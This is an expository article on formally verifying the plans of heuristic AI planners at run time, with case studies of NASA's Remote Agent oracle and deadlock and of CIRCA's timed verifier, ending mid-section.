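# Checking AI planners at run time: formal verification of plans found by heuristic search

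## Why check a planner's output while it runs

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a planner, computes a sequence of actions, called a plan, that should lead from the current situation to a goal. The planner receives a description of the situation, the goal and a list of available actions. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, trace the field to about 1966 and the wish to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, list space missions, search and rescue, and logistics among its current uses and consider them safety-critical.

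Many planners are heuristic, meaning that they search for a plan using estimates of which options look promising. These estimates make the planners fast but do not prove that the plan is safe. Formal verification can provide such a proof by using mathematical methods to establish whether a system, or in this case a plan, meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers mostly use these methods before a system enters service. A run-time check applies them once the system is in service, to the plan that the planner has just produced, before or while a machine carries it out.

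One reason to check plans at run time is practical. Rueß and Burton (2022) observe in *Safe AI* that current safety certification requires correct and complete specifications before operation starts, and that systems that make their own decisions in open environments break this assumption. Nobody can list in advance every plan a planner will produce, because each depends on the situation and goal at the time. But once a plan exists, it is finite and often short, so another program can check it.

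### What a planner works from

A planner reasons over a domain model, a formal description of the world's possible states and the actions that change them. Aiello and Georgievski use the example of a person at home, described by three yes/no facts (inside or outside, has the keys or not, door locked or not), which give 2^3 = 8 states. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. Unlocking requires the keys and a locked door. If the person starts inside without the keys and the door is locked, the plan "get keys, unlock, exit" reaches the goal of being outside with the keys. "Unlock" could not come first, because the person does not yet have the keys, so its preconditions are not met.

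A state *s* is the set of facts that are true. An action *a* is allowed in *s* if all its preconditions are in *s*. Applying it leads to the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), which removes the facts that *a* makes false and then adds those it makes true. A plan solves the problem if every action is allowed in the state where it is applied and the last state contains the goal. This is classical planning, which assumes that the starting state is fully known, each action has one outcome and nothing else changes the world.

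A typical heuristic estimates how many actions remain between a state and the goal, and the planner explores states with low estimates first. *Monitoring Plan Optimality using Landmarks and Domain Independent Heuristics* describes the saving in search time as substantial. A bad estimate slows the search or lengthens the plan, but it does not make the plan invalid, because the planner uses only actions that the domain model allows. A heuristic planner without bugs therefore returns plans that are valid in its own model. A further check is still useful because the planner may have bugs, the domain model may be wrong or omit a safety requirement, and actions may have several outcomes.

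A checker can accept a bad plan if the domain model is wrong. In the formal version of the house example, as printed, "exit" has a single precondition, that the person is inside. A checker using that model would accept the two-step plan "get keys, exit", which takes the person through a locked door. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a plan or program conforms to a stated model and requirements, from validation, which checks whether the model and requirements fit the world and what people need from the system. The two-step plan passes verification even though the model fails validation. Planning researchers use the words loosely. For example, a "plan validator" simulates a plan on the domain model and reports whether every step is allowed and the goal is reached, which is strictly verification.

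### Model checking and run-time monitoring

Model checking automatically searches all behaviours of a formal model of a system for a violation of a stated property. Engineers usually write the property in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". For example, "the two airlock doors are never both open" becomes *always not (inner open and outer open)*. This is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. If the search finds a violation, the model checker returns a counterexample, the exact sequence of steps that leads to it.

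State explosion is a persistent problem in model checking. Every yes/no fact added to a model doubles the number of possible states, so 20 facts give about a million states and 40 give about a trillion. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, divide the effort of model checking into writing the models, running the search and rewriting the models until the search finishes. Writing the models can take most of the effort. When a NASA team checked parts of the executive of Remote Agent, an experimental spacecraft controller that later froze in flight because of a deadlock, building the model by hand took about a month and a half of work and the verification took less than a week.

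The number of states is a poor predictor of running time, however. Menzies and Pecheur also report that a model checker processed a 10^50-state model of a Mars propellant plant in under a minute. The tool represented large sets of states as single formulas, and no state was more than three transitions from the start.

Run-time monitoring takes much less computation. A monitor checks only the current execution against a formal property as events arrive, so the size of the full state space hardly affects the work required. Menzies and Pecheur describe its use on the controller of NASA's K9 rover, 35,000 lines of C++ that carried out flexible plans from a planning program. For each test plan, the researchers derived temporal properties from the plan's meaning and used a monitor to check whether the controller satisfied them. This exposed a flaw in how the controller interpreted plans, which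 also occurred in field tests. The weakness of monitoring is its coverage, the share of requirements and possible executions that a check examines, because a monitor checks only executions that actually happen.

### Finding a plan and checking one

Suppose a warehouse robot's domain model has 20 yes/no facts, such as whether a particular door is open, whether the arm holds a crate, and whether the battery is above its reserve. The model has 2^20 = 1,048,576 states. The robot must never have both airlock doors open, and a planner returns a plan of 12 steps, each with one fixed outcome.

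Checking this plan takes 26 tests: 12 precondition tests, one before each step; 13 tests of the safety property, one in the starting state and one after each step; and one test of the goal at the end. The safety tests are separate from the precondition tests because the preconditions may be incomplete. If the model's author gave "open outer door" the precondition "robot at outer door" but left out the condition on the inner door, a plan could satisfy every precondition, reach the goal and still break the airlock rule.

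Finding the plan can take far more work than checking it. With eight allowed actions in every state, there are 8^12, or about 69 billion, sequences of 12 actions. A planner that records the states it has visited never has to visit more than the 1,048,576 possible states, and with a good heuristic it may visit only a few hundred. But adding ten more facts raises the maximum to over a billion states, while checking a 12-step plan still takes 26 tests.

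*On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) sets out general results on this gap for classical planning. Checking a plan takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the input. Deciding whether a plan within a given length exists is NP-complete if the permitted length is modest, and PSPACE-complete if it may be exponential in the size of the problem. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for either. Practical problems also get large quickly. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million possible instances of one "load" action in a logistics problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations.

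Checking a plan is not always easy. Longer plans take longer to check, and in the robot's model even a shortest plan could in principle have 1,048,575 steps. Checking that a plan is the shortest possible is also much harder than checking that it works. In hierarchical planning, where a plan must also follow from prescribed ways of breaking tasks into subtasks, Lin and colleagues report that even the basic check is NP-complete.

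### When checking stops being cheap

If the robot's plan has 20 steps, each with two possible outcomes, the plan has up to 2^20 = 1,048,576 executions. A plan that works in all of them without the robot observing which outcomes occurred is called a conformant plan. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking (2011)* requires that every action's preconditions hold whenever the action occurs, and that every state in which the plan can end is a goal state.

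A checker can follow every branch in turn. *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (Haslum and Jonsson, 1999) notes that such a depth-first exploration needs little memory but exponential time in the worst case. Checking the robot's plan this way takes 1,048,575 precondition tests, 2,097,151 safety tests and 1,048,576 goal tests, or about 4.2 million in total, compared with the earlier 26. A modern computer can do that in moments, but with 40 uncertain steps the number of executions exceeds a trillion.

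Following branches one by one repeats work when different executions arrive in the same state. A checker can instead track the set of states the robot might be in, called a belief state, and update the whole set after each step. How much work this saves depends on how many different states the outcomes produce. If each of the 20 steps may or may not trip the same dust alarm, at most two states are possible at any moment and 82 tests suffice. If each step leaves a different one of the 20 facts uncertain, no two executions reach the same state, and a checker that lists states one at a time again needs 4.2 million tests. A compact formula, such as "any combination of these facts", may still describe such a set, but no known encoding stays compact for every problem.

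Checking a plan takes much more computation when uncertain outcomes multiply faster than they merge or compress. *Message-Based Web Service Composition, Integrity Constraints, and Planning under Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Bertoli and colleagues, 2014) reports that checking a fixed plan is coNP-complete in common forms of conformant planning. One bad execution refutes a plan and is easy to confirm, but no known polynomial-time method can always establish that none exists. Checking can become harder still if the model also contains general background rules that every state must obey. Verification stays hard even when plan length is polynomially bounded, according to *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014).

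Finding a conformant plan is also harder than checking one. Haslum and Jonsson prove that deciding whether such a plan exists is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. The search runs over sets of states, and the number of possible sets of the robot's roughly a million states has 315,653 digits.

Conformant planning and one form of model checking are close to being the same problem. In *On Conformant Planning and Model-Checking of ∃\*∀\* Hyperproperties*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) prove that every conformant planning problem can be translated into a model-checking problem of the form "there is one execution such that all executions with the same actions reach the goal", and that model-checking problems of this general form can be translated back into conformant planning. In practice, existing model checkers struggled with the translated planning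 problems.

### Planner, domain model or plan

An engineer can check a planning system by examining the planner's code, the domain model or the individual plans. *Planning meets verification and validation in a knowledge engineering environment* (Orlandini, Bernardi and Cesta, 2014) describes a design tool with separate services for checking all three. A proof about the code would cover every future plan, but planners are large programs that engineers keep tuning, and even a flawless planner produces faulty plans from a faulty domain model.

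Shrinah and Eder show that checking the domain model at design time can raise false alarms, although one successful check would cover all plans that the model permits. The usual method leaves the goal open and uses a model checker to search for any sequence of actions that breaks the safety property. In their cave-diving example, the property is that a diver never drowns. The model checker returns a sequence in which the diver prepares one oxygen tank, enters the water, swims to the first location and has no oxygen left to swim back. The model allows this sequence, but the planning goals in this domain require the diver to return to the surface, so no sound planner (one whose plans always reach the goal) would return it. Designers who treat such reports as real faults may restrict the model needlessly, and may block good plans or introduce real errors.

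They solve this by including the goal in the property. The model checker has to establish ¬(F ¬*p* ∧ F *g*), where *p* is the safety condition, *g* is the goal and F means "eventually". The formula holds if no execution both breaks the condition and reaches the goal. They also disable all actions once the goal holds, so that a violation counts only if it happens before the goal is reached. The search then found no violation in the diving model, where the goal was to take a photograph and return safely.

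They compared how many states the new and old checks examined on two artificial models, each with 1,048,576 states, as many as the robot has. When a violation lay closer to the start than the goal did, the new check examined more states than the old one because it also had to find a route to the goal. On a model without violations, the model checker Spin examined fewer states with the new check because it could stop at the goal.

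A pass from the constrained check holds for only one starting state and one goal. It also assumes that the planner never includes superfluous actions, a condition many fast heuristic planners are not guaranteed to meet. The older, unconstrained check may raise irrelevant alarms, but a pass covers every goal from that starting state. Neither check suits a machine whose situation and goals change by the hour. Checking each plan as it is produced avoids this problem because the starting state, the goal and all the actions, including any superfluous ones, are known by then. However, the check must be repeated for every plan and must finish in time.

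### Where the check sits

A run-time check can be part of the planner's search. The planner then tests partial plans as it builds them and drops those that break a requirement before completing them. The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Checking 10,000 candidates takes only 260,000 tests if they resemble the robot's 12-step plan, but about 42 billion if they resemble the uncertain 20-step plan.

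A run-time check examines one finished plan before the machine executes it. A separate program can do this, so the result does not depend on the planner's code being correct. Some planners also produce a certificate, which is evidence that a simpler program can confirm. The machine needs a fallback in case the plan fails the check or time runs out. An automated car, for example, can keep a stopping manoeuvre ready.

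Unlike the earlier checks, a monitor that runs during execution can use observations of the world. For example, it can detect that a door the model lists as open is shut. Observations also reduce how much is left to check. If the robot's sensors reveal the outcomes of its first ten uncertain steps, at most 2^10 = 1,024 possible executions of the rest of the plan remain. However, the monitor may raise an alarm too late, when the robot is already in the airlock and has no safe action left.

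A claim that a planner's output "is verified" can therefore mean very different things. Its meaning depends on the answers to six questions, which are given here for the robot's 12-step plan.

| Question | The robot's airlock check |
|---|---|
| What does it check? | One 12-step plan, from the robot's present state |
| Against what model? | The planner's own 20-fact domain model, plus an airlock rule written separately |
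| When? | After planning, before the first step |
| At what cost? | At most 26 tests |
| With what guarantee? | The plan reaches the goal and the doors are never both open, provided that the model is right and every step has its listed effect |
| What happens on failure? | The robot stays where it is and the planner searches again |

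## Remote Agent: checking a spacecraft planner against flight rules

In May 1999 Remote Agent, NASA's experimental spacecraft controller, took over the probe Deep Space 1. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, call this the first time an artificially intelligent agent controlled a NASA spacecraft. Ground controllers usually send a spacecraft a timed sequence of commands, built to respect every operating constraint they know of. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation or running the ion engine, and worked out the commands on board. No human could step in between the planner producing a plan and the spacecraft starting to carry it out. The plan directed navigation, power and the spacecraft's orientation, so a single bad command sequence could have endangered the mission.

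### Planner, executive and diagnosis

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes how the parts of Remote Agent worked together. A mission manager picked the goals for the next stretch of the mission, and the planner turned them into a plan. The executive broke the plan's activities into commands, sent them and followed their progress. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor data with a model of the spacecraft, inferred which component had failed and recommended a repair.

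A Remote Agent plan was more complicated than the warehouse robot's list of 12 steps. It consisted of parallel timelines for the camera, the engine, the spacecraft's attitude (the direction it faces) and so on, and each activity or state filled an interval on one of them. The domain model contained constraints of the form "if the plan contains an interval of type A, it must also contain an interval of type B with a given timing relative to the first". The planner added intervals until no conflicts remained. Heuristics guided its choices, and when it got stuck, it undid the most recent choice and tried another. The executive typically allowed one to four hours for planning.

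Before requesting its first plan, Remote Agent's executive put the spacecraft into an idle state in which it could stay indefinitely without harm. If a fault occurred that the executive could not repair, it dropped the plan, returned the spacecraft to an idle state and requested a new plan. Ground controllers or the spacecraft's own fault protection could also shut Remote Agent down with one command. But the executive could not recognise an incorrect plan and would have started executing it like any other. The team therefore had to establish before the flight that the planner did not produce such plans.

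### Turning a plan into a database

The team did this by running the planner on many test problems and examining the plans. Reading them by hand was slow, so Martin Feather and Ben Smith of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory automated the job. Software engineers call a program that decides whether a test result is right a test oracle. Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, explain how theirs worked:

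1. Feather designed the database by hand, with a format for recording a plan's activities.
2. For each new plan, a program loaded every activity into the database.
3. A translator converted each constraint in the planner's language into a database query.
4. The database ran the queries and reported, for each constraint, either a confirmation or an anomaly.

One constraint concerned the ion engine. Every idle interval had to begin exactly when one thrust interval ended and end exactly when another began, so that the engine's schedule had no gaps. The translator split this into two queries, so that an anomaly would point to the half that had failed. The query for the end of the idle interval was, in essence:

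∀*x* [Idle(*x*) → ∃*y* (Thrust(*y*) ∧ meets(*x*, *y*))]

Here meets(*x*, *y*) is true if *x* ends when *y* starts. Suppose a plan has the engine thrusting from hour 0 to hour 10, idle from hour 10 to hour 12, and thrusting again from hour 13. The database finds the idle interval, searches for a thrust interval that starts at hour 12, and reports an anomaly because there is none. The query that checks the start of the idle interval succeeds, because the first thrust interval ends at hour 10.

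The oracle worked much like the plan validators that researchers later used in planning competitions. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes. Feather and Smith report checking thousands of test cases against hundreds of flight rules, the requirements that every plan for a spacecraft must satisfy. The planner's model had more than 200 time constraints. When the constraints changed, as they did several times, the team ran the translator again, and it needed a manual correction only once.

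Menzies and Pecheur classify the method as run-time monitoring after the fact, but the oracle ran only during ground tests.

### Checking against more than the planner's own model

Queries translated from the planner's own constraints have the same gaps as its domain model, and Smith and colleagues saw little point in validating the model against itself. They wrote a small second set of requirements in first-order logic, like the query above, and had spacecraft engineers review English versions. This let the oracle check the domain model as well as the plans, although the requirements could still be incomplete and an English version might not match its formula.

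Smith also added queries for rules that the planner's language could not express directly. The modellers had broken each of these rules into several simpler constraints meant to have the same combined effect. If the modellers had made a mistake, a plan could satisfy all the constraints and still violate the original rule. The database language was more expressive, so Smith could often write the original rule as one query and test plans against it.

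A pass alone did not give testers enough information. A rule about thrusting holds automatically in a plan with no thrusting, so passing it is no evidence that the planner handles the engine correctly. The oracle listed such cases separately so that testers could see which constraints a plan had exercised. It also listed constraints it could not settle yet. Each plan covered only part of the mission, perhaps a week, and a constraint on its last activities might depend on what came next. In that case the oracle passed the plan but recorded what remained to be checked in the following one.

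Feather and Smith also checked each plan's rationale, a record of the constraints that the planner had taken into account for each activity. The rationale was redundant for judging safety, since a plan is safe if its schedule satisfies the constraints. The oracle checked that the rationale listed exactly the constraints it had itself found to be involved in the plan. A mismatch meant a mistake in the planner or in the oracle.

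This helped most with errors in the oracle itself, especially when it wrongly accepted bad plans, which would otherwise go unnoticed. Wrongly rejected good plans were easier to spot. Real anomalies were rare, so when Feather's unfinished program reported many of them, the cause was generally his own misunderstanding of the planner's language. The comparison with the rationale could expose a constraint that the oracle had overlooked, and Feather also planted errors in good plans to see whether the oracle caught them. These precautions are evidence, but not proof, that the check was sound, meaning that it never accepted a plan that violated a stated property. The comparison also could not reveal a constraint that was missing from the domain model, since it would be missing from the rationale too.

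### What testing found, and what it left out

Smith and colleagues ran two sets of tests. One changed a single input at a time from a scenario known to work, and the other covered every pair of the chosen input values. A simple oracle checked whether the planner found a plan in time, and the database oracle checked whether the plan was correct. The table shows the bugs these tests exposed and those found through separate interface tests or by chance during development.

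| Kind of bug | Systematic tests | Interface tests and development |
|---|---|---|
| No plan within the time limit | 32 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 42 | 9 |
| Interface with other software | 28 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 129 | 64 |

So bugs that led to incorrect plans were not unusual, even if few plans were wrong by the time Feather was building his oracle.

Most of the effort in this work was human labour. Running and analysing 289 cases took about six work-weeks. Updating and debugging the tests took 3 work-weeks and reviewing the output took 1.5, while starting the tests and the oracles took only 0.1. A run-time check would avoid much of this labour, because the spacecraft would only have to stay idle and request another plan when one failed, without diagnosing the fault.

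The 289 cases were also a tiny sample of the billions of possible inputs. Most were variations on two scenarios that the team expected to fly, one lasting 12 hours and the other six days. In March 1999, the Deep Space 1 project imposed new restrictions, and the team had to compress the six-day scenario into two days. With no slack between activities, the planner had to undo more of its choices and sometimes ran out of time. The systematic tests also missed a bug that depended on the combination of how long the engine took to start, how soon the next navigation photographs were due, and how long the spacecraft took to turn towards the first asteroid.

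An incident in flight shows the same limitation. While the planner was working on its first plan, data from the spacecraft showed its search taking a different path from the one the team had seen on the ground. Nayak and colleagues traced this to a file of asteroid goals that differed between the spacecraft and the ground testbed, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem from the one it solved in rehearsal. The plan was correct, but the team's confidence in it rested on tests of other plans. A run-time check would have examined the plan the spacecraft was about to execute.

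### The deadlock

The experiment started on the morning of Monday 17 May and went well until about 7 a.m. the next day, when controllers noticed that Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop as expected. The executive had frozen. The spacecraft was in no danger. The team gathered data and ended the run with about 70% of the objectives achieved. By late afternoon they had found the cause, a deadlock in which two threads (parts of a program that run side by side) were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

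A NASA Ames group had found the same kind of error two years earlier, in another part of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how the group used the model checker Spin on the executive's core services, the code that let several tasks run at once without interfering with each other. A task that needed the camera on, for example, first had to lock that condition so that no other task could switch the camera off. The group reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model with a limited number of tasks. They then checked that a task releases all its locks before it ends, and that if a locked condition unexpectedly fails, every task that relies on it eventually stops.

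Spin found five errors. Four were concurrency errors, which appear only when threads interleave in certain orders, and the fifth merely made some code run twice. Each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds. Havelund and colleagues estimated that the modelling took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks. The month and a half of work mentioned earlier, which Pecheur also reports in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, is closer to the calendar time than to the labour.

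One of the five errors was in a background thread that checked for failed conditions and then slept until something changed. To avoid missing a change, the thread kept a count of events and went to sleep only if the count was the same as at its last check. But if another thread signaled an event after this comparison and before the first thread went to sleep, the first thread slept anyway and missed the event. The remedy is to put the comparison and the start of the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code that no other thread can interrupt.

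The code that failed in flight had the same gap between comparing and waiting. The consequences were worse there because the thread that sent the missed signal then waited for a reply from the thread that had gone to sleep. This had not happened in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. Testers may never see a rare ordering of threads because they do not control the order in which threads run, whereas a model checker tries every ordering in the model.

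After the failure, the Ames group tested whether model checking could have found the bug. They received the executive's source code without being told where the error was. Over a weekend, some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others built a small model from them and ran a model checker, which reported the deadlock. Members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, which greatly helped them narrow the search, so the test was not quite blind.

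The 1997 analysis could not have prevented the deadlock, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis ended. The group was also evaluating the technique, not certifying Remote Agent. Even so, the episode is good evidence that model checking finds errors that matter in practice and ordinary testing can miss.

The deadlock also shows a limit of checking plans. The fault was in the executive, the program that carried out the plan, so it would still have frozen even if the database oracle had confirmed every constraint. Checking the executed commands before the flight would not necessarily have helped either. Pecheur reports that a group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a database to check about 60 logs of messages from Remote Agent tests, and that all of them met the flight rules and the requirements on message order. The deadlock had never occurred in a test, so no log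 could contain it. During the flight, a monitor that compared commands with the plan could have detected that the command to stop the engine was missing, but only once it was overdue.

The spacecraft's state can also differ from the state that a plan check assumes. The team designed a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives and ran it on the Friday without the fix they had written for the deadlock. The project had decided not to send the fix because it had received too little testing and the deadlock was unlikely to recur. The deadlock did not recur, but some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, which left Remote Agent with an incorrect record of the spacecraft's state. The mismatch was harmless, and Remote Agent completed its objectives, but a checker that started from the wrong state could approve a dangerous plan.

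### Proposals to check on board

Pecheur's survey of this work includes an early proposal to run formal checks during operation. It concerns systems that change their own behaviour in service, for instance by learning. Engineers cannot fully analyse such a system in advance because its later versions do not exist yet. Pecheur suggested "run-time incremental verification", in which a program verifies the parts of the system that a change touches before allowing the change to take effect. He had reconfigurations in mind, but a newly generated plan raises the same difficulty. He also warned that on-board verification during operation may face very tight limits on time and memory.

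Deep Space 1's processor ran at 20 MHz, and Remote Agent could use up to 45% of it and 32 MB of memory. In tests the agent's memory use peaked at about 29 MB, which left about 3 MB. The Spin searches of 1997 needed 2 to 7 MB, though they covered only small models of part of the executive. Time might have been less of an obstacle for a check like Feather and Smith's. Even if it had run ten times slower on the spacecraft than on the ground, it would have added some 20 minutes to a planning period of one to four hours.

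Model checkers can differ greatly in speed. Pecheur describes an experiment in which researchers translated a small planning model of a robot for three of them. SMV, which represents whole sets of states as formulas, took 0.05 seconds, while Spin and Murphi, which list states one by one, took about 30 seconds each. The analysis revealed several flaws in the model that testing had missed. But the translation left out all information about durations, which matter a great deal in a spacecraft plan. Tools that could handle time existed, but Pecheur judged that they did not yet scale to models of realistic size.

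In 2003, researchers at a NASA Goddard software engineering workshop proposed run-time model checking for planning and scheduling software, with the FireSat satellite as a case study. *What About Autonomous Satellite (Best Paper)* describes a 2020 design for Earth observation satellites that can change part of their mission plan in flight. A mechanism formally proved correct ensures that the new plan is safe. The designers compare it to a bytecode verifier, which inspects software before a computer is allowed to run it. The proof addresses a weakness of the Remote Agent oracle, whose correctness rested on testing and cross-checks.

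### Checking rover plans by hand

In normal operation, NASA staff checked each plan for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity by hand. *Testing Planning Domains (without Model Checkers)*, by Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, describes the routine for the two rovers, which began exploring Mars in January 2004. Europa 2, a planner on Earth, produced a plan from the scientists' goals. Staff then had to compare the plan with the flight rules and send it to the rover before the next Martian day began.

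The work was slow and had a daily deadline. Many flight rules are simple enough for a computer to check. Raimondi and colleagues give the example of a rule that all instruments must be stowed when the rover is moving, which in temporal logic becomes *always (not moving or stowed)*. They found that most flight rules fit a few standard patterns like this one.

They wanted to make the daily check faster, rather than automate it, by using the planner to test the domain model beforehand. Their method turns a flight rule into planning goals, one of which is that the rover at some point moves with an instrument unstowed. If the planner finds a plan that meets this goal, the domain model permits a violation, and the plan shows how it can happen. Engineers don't need a separate model checker or a translation into its language, which had limited the size of the models that earlier projects could check.

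The method is less informative when the planner finds no forbidden plan. Pecheur points out that planners rely on heuristic algorithms, which can fail to find a solution even when one exists. A failed search therefore does not prove that the model rules out such a plan, and the planner might still produce one from a different starting state and with different goals.

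## CIRCA: a timing verifier inside the planner's search

CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-Time Control Architecture, runs a model checker inside the planner's search, after each decision about what to do in a state. Feather and Smith's oracle, by contrast, checked Remote Agent's plans after the planner had finished them. David Musliner developed CIRCA at the University of Michigan in the early 1990s, and he and Robert Goldman later extended it with colleagues at Honeywell and the research company SIFT. Researchers have used it with mobile robots, simulated aircraft and a real model aircraft.

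CIRCA is meant for machines that can fail by acting too late, such as a drone that must respond to a missile within seconds, so the check has to cover time as well as the order of events. CIRCA's plans are controllers, which assign an action, or no action, to every state the machine might get into, unlike the warehouse robot's plans, which are lists of steps.

### Planning and control side by side

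Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1995) point out in *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans* that finding a plan can take several orders of magnitude longer in the worst case than on average. A machine with a deadline cannot safely wait for such a search, so CIRCA splits the work between two subsystems. The planning subsystem may take as long as it needs, while the real-time subsystem only runs a finished controller, which makes its response times predictable.

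The real-time side runs a repeating schedule of test-action pairs. In the 1995 example, a robot arm packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. It fails if a part falls off the belt, or if an emergency light comes on and the arm does not press a button within 30 seconds. One pair tests whether the gripper holds a rectangular part and, if so, places the part in the box. The test takes at most 0.2 seconds and the action at most 2.5 seconds, and the pair must run at least once every 11.2 seconds. In the worst case, the gripper picks up the part just after a test has started. The next test starts at most 11.2 seconds later, and the test and action together take at most 2.7 seconds, so the part is in the box within 13.9 seconds.

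Meanwhile, the planning side builds the next controller. In *Hard Real-time Mode Logic Synthesis for Hybrid Control*, Goldman, Pelican and Musliner give the example of a drone that flies to its target under one controller while the planner prepares another for photographing it. Splitting a mission into phases keeps each search small. It also helps the real-time side react faster, because it has fewer threats to watch for at any one time.

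### An action that is correct but too slow

CIRCA's domain model includes the longest time each action can take and the shortest time each process outside the machine's control can take. Sudden events, such as an instrument breaking, can happen at any moment. An action pre-empts a threat if the action's longest delay is shorter than the threat's shortest delay, because the action then always happens first.

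The researchers often used a problem based on the Cassini spacecraft's arrival at Saturn. Cassini had to fire its engine while an inertial reference unit, an instrument that tracks the spacecraft's orientation and motion, kept it on course. In the model, the unit can break without warning. If it breaks during the burn, the spacecraft may go out of control as soon as 5 time units later. A backup unit takes between 45 and 60 time units to warm up.

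Suppose the planner decides to start the engine while the backup is still cold, and to respond to a breakdown by warming up the backup. Without clocks this looks correct, because it leads to a state with a working unit. With clocks, the following can happen:

1. The engine is burning and the main unit breaks, which starts the threat's clock.
2. The controller switches on the backup's heater within 1 unit.
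3. The clock reaches 5 while the backup is still warming up, and the spacecraft goes out of control.

The planner has to change an earlier decision and warm up the backup before the burn. Switching on the heater, warming up and starting the engine take at most 1 + 60 + 1 = 62 time units, and the model allows 1,000 before a missing burn counts as a failure. With the backup already warm, the controller only has to switch to it if the main unit breaks.

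Comparing one action with one threat is not always enough. Suppose switching to the backup takes two actions of up to 3 units each. Each action alone is faster than the threat, but together they can take 6 units, and the threat's clock does not restart between them. Goldman, Musliner and Pelican, in *Model-based Verification for Automatic Synthesis of Real-time Controllers*, compare this to finding a bomb in a room. Your safety depends on both how fast you can throw it out of the window and how long its timer has already been running. CIRCA uses a model checker because whether an action comes in time depends on the whole path to the current state.

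### The search loop

CIRCA builds a controller one state at a time, in a loop that Goldman, Pelican and Musliner (2004), in *Guiding Planner Backjumping Using Verifier Traces*, set out:

1. The planner picks a reachable state that has no decision yet. At first, only the starting states are reachable.
2. For each uncontrolled change possible in that state, it decides whether to pre-empt the change. It must pre-empt every change that leads to failure.
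3. A heuristic chooses one action for the state, or none.
4. The planner translates the partial controller into a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks, and the verifier searches it for a path to failure or a pre-emption that comes too late.
5. If the verifier finds one, it returns the path as an error trace, and the planner goes back to change a decision.
6. Otherwise, the planner works out which states are now reachable. It stops when all of them have a decision.

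The verifier assumes that undecided states, those for which the planner has not yet made a decision, are safe, and it follows paths no further once they reach one. In the Cassini example, it would first accept switching on the heater, because that action takes at most 1 unit and leads to an undecided state. The failure appears once the planner tries to plan for that state. Checking a partial controller can therefore miss failures, but any failure it finds is real in the model. No undecided states remain at the end, so the last check covers the whole controller.

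The planner ignores clocks and leaves them to the verifier. Including clocks in the planner's states could multiply the number of states by *k*^*n* for *n* processes that each last up to *k* time units, or by ten billion for five processes of up to 100 units. The planner also never builds states that its decisions have made unreachable. In one version of the robot-arm problem, Musliner and colleagues counted over 5,100 possible states. The planner generated 330 of them, and the finished controller could reach only 158.

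Because the verifier runs after every choice of action, its speed largely determines the planner's. CIRCA first used Kronos, a general-purpose model checker for timed automata, which needed a complete new model for every call. In *Synthesis-Specific Verification*, Musliner and Goldman replaced it with a verifier that works directly from the planner's own model and generates states only as it reaches them. On a set of test problems, total verification time fell from 31.4 to 13.2 seconds. However, the new verifier is somewhat less independent of the planner, since an error in the shared model or code can now cause mistakes in both.

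### Jumping back to the responsible decision

The simplest way to repair a failed controller is chronological backtracking, which revises the most recent decision first, as Remote Agent's planner did. This wastes time if that decision had nothing to do with the failure. Goldman and colleagues give an example with four states. The planner has chosen an action that leads from state 1 to state 2, another from state 2 to state 3, and no action in state 3. It has also decided not to pre-empt a process that can take the machine from state 1 to state 4. State 4 contains a threat, and every available action is too slow.

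Chronological backtracking would now try every alternative in states 3 and 2, along with everything that follows from them. None of these alternatives can prevent the failure, because the path to it runs directly from state 1 to state 4. Backjumping skips the decisions in states 3 and 2 and returns to state 1.

CIRCA uses the error trace to find the decisions responsible for the error. The planner keeps its decisions on a stack, with the newest on top, and matches each step of the trace to entries on the stack.

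| Step in the error trace | Decisions held responsible |
|---|---|
| An action or a sudden event leads to another state | The choice of action in the state before it |
| An uncontrolled process leads to another state | The decision on whether to pre-empt that process |
| A threat leads to failure | The choice of action in the state before it |
| A process occurs although the planner meant to pre-empt it | The choice of action and the decision to pre-empt |

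In the example, the trace "state 1, state 4, failure" points to the decision not to pre-empt the process in state 1 and to the choice of action in state 4. When every action in state 4 has failed, only the decision in state 1 is left, so the planner removes everything above it from the stack and tries to pre-empt the process.

Goldman and colleagues prove that, if the verifier is correct, these jumps never skip a safe controller the planner would otherwise have found. If a partial controller passed its check and a larger version of it fails, the path to failure must go through a state the planner has decided on since that check, so the trace always points to at least one newer decision.

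They tested the method by running the same planner with and without backjumping. The verifier checked every partial controller in both cases, but without backjumping the planner ignored the trace and undid its latest decision. They used two sets of problems designed to mislead the heuristic. In one, an attractive chain of actions led to a goal that the machine could not pursue safely. As the chain grew to eight steps, the running time rose exponentially without backjumping and linearly with it. In the other, the planner had to find the right order for a series of actions, and the heuristic always suggested a wrong one first. Backjumping helped less here because the latest action always contributed to the failure, so the planner still had to work through the possible orders.

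The third set consisted of 23 problems that the team already used to test CIRCA, some of them derived from real applications. Backjumping had clear advantages on the medium and large problems and no measurable cost on the others. The paper gives figures for three of them:

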